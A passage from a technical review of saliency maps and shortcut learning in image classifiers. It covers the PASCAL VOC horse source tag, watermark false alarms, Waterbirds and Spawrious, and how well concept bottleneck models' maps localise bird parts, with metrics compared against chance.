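People who saw only predictions rated the flawed model 4. SmoothGrad maps lowered the rating to 3, the middle of the scale, and warning people about shortcuts did not lower it further. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model, probably because TCAV tests a suspected shortcut directly and leaves less to interpret. However, someone must think of the shortcut before TCAV can test for it.

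After seeing LIME's explanations, nearly all the students in the husky and wolf experiment identified the snow as the classifier's shortcut. But the snow filled much of the picture, and the students also saw two classifier mistakes that suggested it.

### The source tag on horse photographs

Shortcuts also turn up in datasets where nobody planted them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found one in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and described it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, a line of text naming where the photograph came from. The title refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

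The team compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both were very accurate. For one horse picture, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) marked the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector classifier it mainly marked the lower left corner, which contained the tag.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then altered the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". The map suggested where to cut, but these edits are much stronger evidence because they directly test whether the score depends on the tag.

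Looking through maps one at a time is slow, so the team also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts many maps into groups:

1. LRP produces a map for every picture of a class.
2. The software shrinks the maps to a common small size.
3. Spectral clustering puts similar maps together. It uses the eigenvalues of a matrix that records how similar each pair of maps is.
4. A large gap between successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups, and a person inspects examples from each group.

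For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse maps fell into four groups. One marked horses and riders, another marked hurdles and other riding equipment, and two marked the source tag, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images. The tag had already stood out in an individual map, and the clustering showed that the classifier used it repeatedly.

SpRAy also found a shortcut that the team had missed when they inspected maps of all 20 classes by hand. The neural network needed square pictures, so the software padded the edges of any that weren't square. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. This is good evidence that maps can reveal an unsuspected shortcut if someone examines many of them together and then tests the suspicion.

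Clustering works less well when few pictures break the pattern. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on datasets in which the smallest groups had only 8 of 800 training pictures. They report that it struggled with this imbalance and with complex features. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) uses a statistical test instead of clustering. It divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and compares the rankings of several models across a whole dataset. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction back to regions of particular training pictures. They report that this revealed small-patch shortcuts that conventional attribution methods missed.

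### False alarms from a watermark

Many people concluded from the horse case that LRP marks a tag because the model has learned to use it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs. They made three training sets. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it was a useful shortcut. In the second it appeared on half the pictures of each animal, and in the third on none.

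The networks trained on the first set used the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, was 0.92 on similar pictures and fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The networks trained on the balanced set scored 0.89 on both sets of test pictures.

Clark and colleagues then measured how strongly five methods marked the watermark: integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, and two other methods based on backward passes. Their measure, relative importance on the watermark, is

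RIW = average importance inside the watermarked area / average importance over the whole picture.

RIW was about 2 when the test picture had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, regardless of the network's training set. In comparisons of networks that had learned the shortcut with networks trained on balanced watermarks, the presence of a watermark explained 61 to 70 per cent of the variation in RIW, while what the networks had learned explained only 2 to 3 per cent. The difference between the two kinds of network was consistent but far too small for a user to tell which kind had produced a given map.

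Clark and colleagues attribute this mostly to how bright and sharp the watermark is. They repeated the experiment with the colour code reversed, so that dark pixels had high values. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well, but some methods, including one version of LRP, now assigned less importance to the watermark than to the same area without it.

Some of these maps may still correctly show which pixels affected the score. The networks that had never seen a watermark in training scored 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half the pictures had one, so the watermark lowered their performance slightly. A network trained on balanced watermarks may also need the watermark's pixels to cancel their effect on the animal underneath. In either case, the score can depend on the watermark even though the network has not learned to treat it as a sign of "dog", so the bright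 patch is not proof of a shortcut.

The horse finding still stands despite this, because it rests on cutting and pasting the tag. LRP also left the tag largely unmarked for the neural network that did not depend on it, so it doesn't always give false alarms. But the newest figures make the 2022 warning more serious, because they come from a controlled test of the same kind of shortcut, with the LRP settings that revealed the horse tag.

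A second experiment used a shortcut with no location. Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures in a training set and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. The AUROC of networks trained on this set fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer matched the class. Since the shortcut affected every pixel, the team measured the share of importance each method gave to lightness, as opposed to hue and saturation. For four of the five methods, this share varied with the brightness of the test picture and was much the same whether or not the network had learned the shortcut.

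The same tendency could mislead someone checking a bird concept. A bird is often the sharpest object in its photograph, so a map might highlight it even when the score depends on something else.

### Waterbirds and Spawrious

Grad-CAM, which was not among the five methods in the watermark study, does respond to learned backgrounds. The evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020. They cut birds out of CUB photos and pasted them onto scenes of land or water, and a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Because the outline of every bird is known, researchers can measure how much of a map lies on the bird.

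Overall accuracy can hide the problem. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) report that a standard network classified 87.6 per cent of the test pictures correctly, but only 65.0 per cent in its worst group. The hardest combination, waterbirds on land, has just 56 training pictures.

Serianni and colleagues varied the share of birds on their usual background from 50 to 100 per cent and trained 20 networks at each level. They compared each Grad-CAM map M₁ with the bird's outline M₂, after scaling both to sum to 1:

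score = Σ M₁M₂ / Σ ((M₁ + M₂)/2)²

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the map misses the bird completely. As the shortcut became stronger, the average score fell from 0.72 to 0.42 and accuracy in the worst group fell from 81 to 21 per cent. That is a drop of about two fifths in the score and about three quarters in accuracy, although Serianni and colleagues write that the two declines match almost exactly in proportion. The maps showed the right trend but understated the damage. These figures are averages over many pictures and networks, so the trend is much clearer than it would be to somebody looking at a single map.

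A score such as 0.42 means little without a comparison, partly because it depends on the attribution method. *AIM* (2025) measured the share of a map's total importance that fell on the bird in networks trained with 95 per cent of birds on their usual background. For the same standard network, the share was 46 per cent with guided Grad-CAM and 31 per cent with guided backpropagation. A change in training that reduced reliance on the background raised these figures to 77 and 52 per cent. The improved network's score with guided backpropagation was therefore only slightly higher than the standard network's score with guided Grad-CAM.

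Most of the tests above used convolutional networks, but many current models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across all of them. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. They also found that Grad-CAM and related methods had high localisation scores in large part because the measure was lenient, using boxes drawn around objects. A stricter measure based on exact outlines removed most of that apparent advantage.

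Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to make *Spawrious*, a set of about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In the simpler version, each breed has its own usual background, for example 97 per cent of bulldogs in a jungle, and the pairings change in the test pictures. In the harder version, two breeds share two backgrounds. Bulldogs and dachshunds might both appear in deserts and jungles, so the background narrows the answer to two breeds, and the model has to use the dog to tell them apart. A correct map of a model that uses this shortcut should mark both the dog and the background.

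Lynch and colleagues used Spawrious to compare training methods. With a standard network, no method exceeded 70 per cent accuracy on the hardest version of the dataset. They inferred from the models' mistakes that the models relied on backgrounds, and did not use saliency maps. Both datasets are still used for this purpose, for instance in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

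Another way to check for a shortcut without a saliency map is to hide part of the picture. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) tested a trained model on 1,000 Waterbirds test pictures, replacing either the background or the foreground with the average colour. The foreground consisted of segments the model itself had selected, so it was not an independent outline of the bird.

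| Visible part | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 84.7 | 70.5 |
| Foreground only | 84.1 | 78.1 |
| Background only | 61.3 | 30.3 |

Removing the background barely changed average accuracy but raised accuracy in the worst group by almost 8 points, so the background had been causing some of the model's errors. With only the background visible, the model was still right more than 90 per cent of the time in two of the four groups, but only about a third of the time in the other two. The model could evidently use the background, although it could classify most birds without it.

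## The 2021 bird study: maps that did not pick out the wing or the leg

A classifier that ignores the background can still base a concept score on the wrong part of the bird. The score for "spotted wing" might depend on the head, and the Waterbirds tests would miss this because they only separate the bird from the background. Margeloiu and colleagues looked for this problem in CBMs in a short 2021 paper for a responsible AI workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They drew saliency maps for concept scores on CUB photographs, and the maps did not single out the wing, the leg or the bill.

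### Maps of three body parts

Margeloiu and colleagues used the same 112 class-level concepts and the same λ of 0.01 as Koh and colleagues. They compared a joint model with an independent one, in which g is trained without the species loss. The independent model should therefore not have any fault that comes from joint training. A sequential model would add nothing here, because it has the same g as the independent model.

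Margeloiu and colleagues applied the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients to the concept scores. For integrated gradients, they used an image of Gaussian noise as the baseline. This avoids the problem of a black baseline matching a black wing, and Sundararajan and colleagues accept noise as a baseline because it contains no object. But *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* warns that a noise value sometimes falls close to the photograph's value at the same pixel, and that pixel then gets almost no share of the attribution. Averaging over many noise images reduces the problem, but Margeloiu and colleagues do not say how many they used.

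For wing pattern, the integrated gradients maps of both models covered the whole bird. For leg colour, none of the three methods marked the leg in either model. For bill shape, Margeloiu and colleagues report that the maps were again concentrated on areas outside the bill.

If the maps are correct, the wing-pattern score could still depend partly on the wing, because its map covers the whole bird. But the leg would contribute almost nothing to the leg-colour score, because that map leaves it out. This is plausible for CUB, where the model has to give the species' leg colour even when grass hides the legs. But legs are thin, so a small correct mark could easily get lost in a noisy map.

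Both models had scored the displayed concepts correctly on all the photographs, so wrong scores can't explain why the maps look odd. But the photographs all came from the training set, so the maps don't show how the models treat new birds. The researchers judged only a handful of pictures, by eye, and computed no localisation score. They could have used CUB's part keypoints to measure the distance from map to body part over thousands of photographs, as later researchers did.

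### What averaging does to a map

"Wing pattern" is not a single concept in these models. Solid, spotted and striped each have their own score and their own map. To get one picture for the whole group, Margeloiu and colleagues averaged the maps:

M(wing pattern) = (M(solid) + M(spotted) + M(striped)) / 3

Integrated gradients are linear, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that this linearity extends to averages, so the combined map explains the average of the three scores. But the wing could determine which score is high and still have little effect on that average. If the model gives one pattern a score near 1 and the other two patterns scores near 0, the average is about a third whichever pattern the wing has.

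An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose that a bird has a solid wing and that the three maps give these shares to its wing and head:

| Map | Wing | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Spotted | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Striped | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Average | 0 | +0.1 |
| Average after dropping the signs | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| Solid minus spotted | +1.3 | 0 |

The wing has the largest share in all three maps, but the average marks only the head. Dropping the minus signs before averaging keeps the wing visible, but the average then marks every place that any of the maps marked, so three compact maps in different places become one broad map. The paper's description of the averaging doesn't mention signs.

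Margeloiu and colleagues also describe a weighted average whose weights are the softmax of the concept values. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. If the values are 1, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so the two absent concepts would still get about two fifths of the weight in the map.

Subtracting one class's map from another's would suit the question better. Smilkov and colleagues do this to see what distinguishes two classes. In the example, subtracting the "spotted" map from the "solid" map removes the head, which counted equally towards both, and leaves the wing.

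Averaging probably doesn't explain the whole result, however. Margeloiu and colleagues print the separate maps for the three wing patterns beside the average, so readers can compare them. Furby and colleagues later mapped single concepts, such as "brown crown", without averaging. They used a different network and a different attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, and their maps also generally covered the whole bird.

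### One concept and the grade of a knee

Margeloiu and colleagues had a second reason to doubt that concept scores measure the concepts they are named after. They also studied models that predict the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays, as a grade from 0 to 3. Radiologists had recorded ten concepts for each X-ray, such as bone spurs. For each concept, the researchers trained models with only that concept in the bottleneck. For comparison, they predicted the grade from the concept's true value.

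A single concept gives limited information about the grade, so a model that passes on only that concept should do about as well as the true value does. The table gives the root mean square error, for which lower is better:

| Source of the concept value | One concept, lowest to highest error | One concept, average error | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.44–0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
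| Sequential model | 0.56–0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent model | 0.58–0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True value | 0.59–0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The joint models did far better with one concept than the true value of that concept allows. They came close to the error of 0.44 that Koh and colleagues report for an ordinary network with no concept training at all. The single score must therefore have carried a lot of other information about the grade, which is leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this form of leakage as

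I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where Ĉ is the model's representation of the concept, C is the true concept, Y is the class or grade, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Joint training makes this kind of leakage cheap. For a single X-ray with concept label c, true grade y and concept score s, the loss with λ = 1 is

(f(s) − y)² + (s − c)²

Suppose two knees both have the concept label 1 but have grades 1 and 3. If g gives both a score of exactly 1, f has to predict the same grade for both. The 'best' prediction is 2, which gives a total loss of 1 + 1 = 2. If g instead gives them scores of 0.95 and 1.05, which a reader would still take for 1, f can learn to map the first to grade 1 and the second to grade 3. This removes the grade error and adds a concept error of only 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.005.

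Because the concept is the same in both knees, whether g outputs 0.95 or 1.05 must depend on something else in the X-ray. If the concept is bone spurs, the output might depend on the width of the gap between the bones. A correct saliency map for the "bone spurs" score would then mark the gap as well as the spurs.

But leakage does not prove that a score comes from the wrong place. The shape of a wing can reveal the species, so a "brown wing" score could leak that information while depending only on the wing. A score could also come from the wrong place without leakage. If it takes wing colour from a head of the same colour, it could carry no more information about the species than the true label does.

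Margeloiu and colleagues do not report how well the one-concept scores in the X-ray experiment matched their labels, so the joint models may have sacrificed some concept accuracy. They mention checking whether a tibia concept corresponds to the tibia, but all the maps they print are of birds. The maps and the strongest evidence of leakage therefore come from different models, trained on different kinds of label.

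On CUB, Margeloiu and colleagues measured how much each concept counted towards the species prediction and compared the result with a predictor that received the true concepts. R², the share of the variation in one set of values that another set accounts for, was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint model. They conclude that the models use concept scores as proxies for information about the species. However, these figures only measure how f weighs the concepts, so they don't show which pixels g uses. Many bird concepts also occur together, so quite different weights can lead to the same species prediction.

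### If the maps are right

If the maps correctly show what the scores depend on, the models are flawed, because they derive wing and leg concepts from the whole bird.

Joint training can't be the only cause, since the independent model's maps had the same problem. This casts doubt on the paper's suggestion that independent training may be the only way to get a CBM that works as intended. The independent models in the X-ray experiment showed little sign of leakage. For birds, though, class-level labels can encourage g to learn what each species looks like as a whole, even if it never receives a species label. Furby and colleagues also suspect that the labels contribute to the problem.

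Concept scores can also carry extra information without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", in a set of handwritten digits from which they had removed all the fours and fives. The true concepts were therefore always absent and could not help with any other task. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept probabilities. It was right 69 per cent of the time, whereas the true concepts would have allowed at most 50 per cent. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that the probability for "is a four", for example, also reflects how close an image is to counting as a four, which depends on the digit's general shape.

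The X-ray results hint at the same effect. Margeloiu and colleagues describe the sequential models as similar to the true concept values, but the sequential models' error was lower for nine of the ten concepts and equal for the other.

Altered photographs also provide some evidence that concept scores can depend on things other than the named part. Koh and colleagues pasted the CUB birds onto new scenes, giving each species its own type of background in training, and then shuffled the pairings for the test. The models got about 7 per cent of concepts wrong, compared with about 3 per cent on the ordinary photographs. Some of the increase may come from the cutting and pasting itself. The rest would mean that the scores depended on the background, which is further from the wing than anything the 2021 maps suggested.

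### If the maps are wrong

The models may use the wing and the leg even though the maps don't show it. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, writing that existing saliency methods may be "ill-equipped" to study CBMs.

The agreement between the three methods is weaker support than it seems, because all three depend on the gradients of the same network and could fail together. The plain gradient is also unreliable when probabilities are close to 1, and Furby and colleagues' models scored "brown crown" at 0.9973 and "pointed wings" at 0.9980.

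Furby and colleagues noticed that the maps for those two concepts looked alike, and inferred that the model probably uses the same features for both, which would be a fault in the model. But a faulty method would also produce similar maps if it mostly highlighted the sharpest object in the photograph, as some methods did with the watermarks on cats and dogs.

Later measurements confirm that the choice of attribution method matters. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard CBM put 22, 28 or 65 per cent of a concept's positive relevance on the correct part of the bird, depending on the method.

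The abstract's claim that concepts "do not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in input space" is stronger than this evidence supports. The printed maps cover only three groups of concepts, and a map of the whole bird at least separates the bird from the sky. Espinosa Zarlenga cites the study for a more modest claim, that a concept score can be accurate without depending only on features of that concept. This claim fits the maps better, but it still depends on the maps being right. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, add that earlier research on this problem used only CUB, which leaves open how CBMs behave with other data and labels.

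### An observation that would separate the two

Looking at more maps of the same kind can't settle the matter, because a fault in the method would affect those too. A better test is to change the bird and record the score. Take a photograph of a bird with spotted wings, and a model that correctly gives "spotted wing" a high score:

| Change to the photograph | If the score depends on the rest of the bird | If the score depends on the wing |
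|---|---|---|
| Make the wing solid and leave the rest alone | Score stays high | Score falls |
| Keep the wing and swap the rest for a species with solid wings | Score falls | Score stays high |

The model has a fault if the results match the middle column, and a map that covers the whole bird is wrong if they match the right-hand column. If both changes lower the score, the model uses the wing together with other parts, and a broad map is roughly correct. The altered bird has to look natural because an odd-looking patch could lower the score by itself. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* later introduced three metrics for whether a concept score depends on the relevant features.

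Another useful check would be to test the maps on a model known to use only the wing, for example because its training pictures contain no other clue. If that model's maps also covered the whole bird, the attribution method would be at fault. Margeloiu and colleagues ran neither test.

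## Measuring how far a saliency map lies from the named bird part

After the 2021 study, researchers used CUB's part keypoints to score thousands of maps, which let them compare models and attribution methods. Of the four measures most relevant here, two use only the map's brightest point, one uses its brightest region, and one adds up the values across the whole map.

These numbers mean little without a baseline for comparison. A map that marks pixels at random will sometimes mark part of the wing, and a map that covers the bird regardless of the concept will often do so.

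### The distance from the brightest pixel

In the pointing game, an older test of saliency maps, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the annotated region. CUB has no outlines or boxes for body parts, so Furby and colleagues measured a distance instead. Their distance pointing game averages it over N photographs:

D = (1/N) Σ ‖m(x) − p(x)‖

Here m(x) is the brightest pixel of the concept's map for photograph x, and p(x) is the keypoint of the part that the concept describes.

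They applied it to the independent CBM on the validation photographs, which were 299 pixels on a side. With layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the brightest pixel was on average about 100 pixels from the keypoint. The plain gradient did about as well. Integrated gradients did about a third worse for most parts, which puts its average near 130 pixels. Integrated gradients, the worst method here, also produced the best-known maps in the 2021 study by Margeloiu and colleagues, which used similar settings.

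Furby and colleagues note that a point 100 pixels away could well lie outside the part. The results look worse when compared with chance. In a square 299 pixels wide, a random pixel is on average 114 pixels from the centre and 156 from another random pixel. Bird parts tend to be nearer the centre than random pixels are, so the average distance from a random peak to a part should fall between those two figures. LRP and the plain gradient were therefore only a little better than chance, and integrated gradients may not have been better at all.

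To exclude noisy maps, the team also averaged only the shortest tenth of the distances, and the methods ranked in the same order. But selecting the shortest distances lowers the average for any method, so a low average here is not evidence of good maps. If peaks fell at random, the nearest tenth would lie in a circle around the keypoint that covers a tenth of the picture. The circle would have a radius of 53 pixels, and the average distance from the keypoint would be two thirds of that, or about 36 pixels.

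Relying on one pixel is also risky. Suppose a map spreads 60 per cent of its relevance evenly over a wing of 3,000 pixels and puts 1 per cent on a single pixel of the eye. Each wing pixel then has 0.02 per cent, so the brightest pixel is in the eye and the map scores poorly for a wing concept. This could easily happen, because the eye stood out more often than any other feature in the team's LRP maps. The distance is also not adjusted for the bird's size. Fifty pixels could separate neighbouring parts of an albatross in close-up or span a distant warbler.

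### A box around the peak

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, dealt with the problem of size by cropping each photograph to the bird and resizing the result. They then drew a box of 90 by 90 pixels around the brightest point of the map and checked whether the annotated part was inside it. Their concept trustworthiness score is the average number of hits:

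S = (1/C) Σ_c (1/|I_c|) Σ_x 1[the part lies inside the box]

C is the number of concepts that describe a part, I_c is the set of photographs that contain concept c, and the last sum runs over those photographs. The term in square brackets is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. As Saralajew and colleagues note, the annotated part is again a CUB keypoint.

The team tested four existing kinds of CBM on five convolutional networks and three vision transformers. A hard CBM passes only yes-or-no concept values to the class predictor. A label-free CBM gets its concepts from a language model and an image-text model, without human labels. A post-hoc CBM adds a concept layer to a network that has already learned to classify. The scores are percentages:

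| Model | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 18.9–26.2 | 11.7–13.7 |
| Hard CBM | 20.6–28.1 | 10.4–15.8 |
| Label-free CBM | 28.1–32.3 | 12.0–18.4 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 34.1–46.4 | 10.7–16.2 |

All of these models named the species correctly for 77 to 82 per cent of the photographs, so species accuracy barely predicts the localisation score. With inputs of 224 pixels, the usual size for such networks, the box covers 16 per cent of the picture. A random peak would therefore score at most 16 per cent, and slightly less for parts near an edge, where some of the box falls outside the picture. The standard CBM scored somewhat higher than that on convolutional networks. On transformers, nearly every score was no better than a random peak's.

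The drop for transformers could mean that they take concepts from worse places in the image, that the saliency maps are less accurate for them, or both. The maps came from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM from when convolutional networks were standard, and a method that does well on those networks may do worse on transformers.

Huang and colleagues chose Grad-CAM++ because it gave the existing CBMs their best localisation scores, so the low scores don't come from picking an unfavourable method. But this means they selected the method for how well it highlights the expected part, which is different from how accurately it shows what the network used.

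They conclude that most concepts of the standard CBM are untrustworthy because the model infers them from unrelated regions. The score can't quite support this. An average of 23 per cent could mean that about a quarter of the concepts nearly always hit and the rest nearly always miss, or that every concept hits in about a quarter of its photographs. The conclusion also assumes that the peak of a saliency map correctly shows where in the image the model infers the concept from.

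### The share of relevance on the target

The energy pointing game uses the whole map. Alshami and colleagues made it one of the grounding tests in CBM-Bench, their suite of measures for CBMs. "Energy" here means the total positive attribution, and the score is the share of it that falls inside the annotated region:

EPG = Σ M·A⁺ / Σ A⁺, where A⁺ = max(A, 0)

A is the attribution of a pixel, M is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and both sums run over all pixels. A map that spreads attribution evenly scores the fraction of the image that the region covers, so if the wing fills 4 per cent of the photograph, the score is 0.04.

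The benchmark covers six models, all built on the same type of convolutional network, ResNet-50. Besides the standard CBM and the concept embedding model (CEM), there is a minimal CBM, which adds noise to limit what each score can carry, and an autoregressive CBM, which predicts each concept in the light of earlier ones. The last two are versions of a stochastic CBM, which models how concepts vary together. On CUB they scored as follows with three attribution methods:

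| Model | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.280 | 0.652 | 0.219 |
| CEM | 0.403 | 0.676 | 0.288 |
| Minimal CBM | 0.260 | 0.525 | 0.293 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 0.376 | 0.646 | 0.271 |
| Stochastic CBM, amortised | 0.371 | 0.684 | 0.293 |
| Stochastic CBM, global | 0.344 | 0.663 | 0.258 |

The choice of method matters much more than the choice of model. The best and worst models differ by at most 0.16 with any one method, while the best and worst methods differ by 0.43 for the standard CBM.

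Which model ranks best also depends on the saliency method. The minimal CBM ranks last under Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM but ties for first under input times gradient. Alshami and colleagues report Spearman correlations between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Input times gradient has a correlation of −0.03 with each of the other two methods. The correlation between Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM is 0.54, but with only six models it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. These two methods also aren't independent, because Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

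That multiplication may explain a good part of the high scores. Suppose the bird fills 12.4 per cent of the picture, and two maps each spread 30 per cent of their relevance evenly over the bird and 70 per cent evenly over the rest. Multiplying the maps pixel by pixel gives the bird a weight of 0.30²/0.124 = 0.73 and the rest a weight of 0.70²/0.876 = 0.56. The product therefore has 56 per cent of its relevance on the bird, nearly double the share in either map, although the model and the information in the maps have not changed.

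The difference in scores also affects CBM-Bench's summary figure, a heuristic "intervention risk" that adds leakage, 1 − EPG, and 1 minus a measure of how distinct the concepts are. The benchmark calculates this risk with Grad-CAM. Using Guided Grad-CAM instead would lower the standard CBM's risk by 0.37 without giving users any better reason to trust its corrections.

### Outlines of the bird, not of its wing

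The CUB scores appear to measure the share of a concept's relevance that fell anywhere on the bird, rather than on the named part. The energy pointing game needs an outline, but CUB marks a wing with one keypoint, and Alshami and colleagues describe no procedure for making part outlines on CUB. In their statistics on annotated regions, they list part sizes for the two other datasets in the benchmark, but only whole-bird sizes, by species, for CUB. This suggests that the CUB regions are outlines of whole birds. If so, the scores don't show whether a wing concept depends on the wing or the head.

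The other two datasets do have part outlines. PartImageNet has 40 part concepts, such as "fish fin" and "car side mirror", and Pascal-Part has 89. The even-map column below is the average size of the annotated regions in the training pictures, so it is approximate. The other columns are for the standard CBM:

| Dataset and region | Even map | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
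| CUB, apparently the whole bird | 0.124 | 0.280 | 0.652 | 0.219 |
| PartImageNet, the part | 0.073 | 0.112 | 0.197 | 0.114 |
| Pascal-Part, the part | 0.054 | 0.064 | 0.082 | 0.050 |

On Pascal-Part, the saliency maps were hardly better than a uniform map, and input times gradient was slightly worse. On PartImageNet, they were 1.5 to 3 times as good as a uniform map.

Resolution explains some of this. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the last layer of a ResNet-50 has a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 2 per cent of the picture. About half of the Pascal-Part concepts are smaller than one cell on average, and an eyebrow covers only 0.1 per cent of the picture. Even a Grad-CAM map that lit up only the correct cell would score about 0.05 for the eyebrow. Input times gradient works on single pixels, so it doesn't have this limit, but it tends to be noisy, and noise scattered over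 the picture pulls the score towards that of an even map.

Alshami and colleagues conclude that CBMs have limited spatial grounding whichever attribution method one uses, so the weak scores are not an artefact of one method. This fairly describes the maps for PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, where no score was above 0.23 across six models and three methods. It does not fit the CUB scores well, which range from 0.22 to 0.68 and probably reflect how well the maps separate bird from background. Low scores from all three methods also do not show whether the problem lies in the models or the maps.

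The benchmark has two further checks on grounding. SUB uses pictures of birds with one attribute changed and needs no saliency map. Semantic coherence does use saliency maps, but needs no outline. It uses a second network, DINOv2, to measure the similarity between the regions that a concept's maps mark in different photographs. On CUB, the average similarity was between 0.46 and 0.52 for all six models. Alshami and colleagues infer that the maps may be consistently too broad, for instance covering the whole object. This is plausible because whole birds resemble one another about as reliably as wings do.

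### The brightest twelfth of the picture

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) studied post-hoc CBMs on CUB in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. To learn a concept such as "grey leg", these models use a simple classifier to find the direction c that best separates a trained network's features for pictures with a grey leg from those for pictures without one. The model's value for "grey leg" in a new picture is the product of c and the picture's features, which the network has averaged over all positions of its last grid.

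This makes an unusually direct map possible. Since the concept value comes from an average over the grid, one can skip the averaging and look at each cell separately:

F(h, w) = (1/d) Σₖ cₖ Eₖ(h, w)

Eₖ(h, w) is feature k at one cell of the grid, and d is the number of features. The average of F over the grid equals the concept value, up to a constant factor. The map therefore divides the value exactly among the cells, without needing a gradient or a baseline. But as with Grad-CAM, a cell's features can depend on parts of the image well outside its own square.

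The concept location metric then marks the brightest α/12 of the pixels and checks whether the keypoint is among them. For the l concepts that contributed most to the species prediction, it is

CLM = (1/l) Σⱼ 1[pⱼ lies in Ωⱼ]

where pⱼ is the keypoint for concept j and Ωⱼ is the marked region. With α = 1 the region is a twelfth of the picture, a rough allowance for one of the 12 body parts. Chance is easy to work out here, because a region placed at random contains the keypoint about as often as its share of the picture. For the single most important concept, the results were:

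| Share of the picture marked | Chance (%) | Keypoint inside (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One twelfth | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| One quarter | 25 | 33.4 |
| One half | 50 | 59.0 |

Aysel and colleagues stress that even when the marked region covered half the image, the keypoint fell outside it 41 per cent of the time. Chance would give 50 per cent, so the maps contained some information about where the part was, but not much.

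In about half of the test pictures, the most important concept was one that the bird did not have according to its labels, such as a white throat on a black-throated American redstart. This makes the scores a little harder to interpret, because it isn't obvious what the map of an absent concept should mark. When Aysel and colleagues instead chose the concept with the highest value, the labels confirmed it in 84 per cent of pictures, but the keypoint was inside the region only 14.9, 39.2 and 54.5 per cent of the time. So absent concepts are not the main reason for the poor scores.

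Post-hoc CBMs were also the best of the existing models in the test by Huang and colleagues, with 34.1 per cent on a ResNet-18, at least twice chance. On the same type of network, the concept location metric was at most 1.8 times chance. The two teams cropped the pictures differently and drew different maps, so the results don't contradict each other, but one can learn little about a type of model from a localisation score without knowing how the test was set up.

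### Maps that find the bird and ignore the concept

Random and even maps set a low bar. The 2021 study raised a more specific worry, that maps mark the whole bird whichever concept they are for. It helps to work out what such a map would score. The figures in the last column below are rough calculations, not measurements:

| Measure | Measured | Random or even map | Map that finds the bird but ignores the concept |
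|---|---|---|---|
| Distance pointing game, LRP | about 100 pixels | 114–156 pixels | about 60–100 pixels |
| Concept trustworthiness score, standard CBM on convolutional networks | 19–26% | at most 16% | up to about 40% |
| Energy pointing game, standard CBM on CUB | 0.22–0.65 | 0.12 | 1 |
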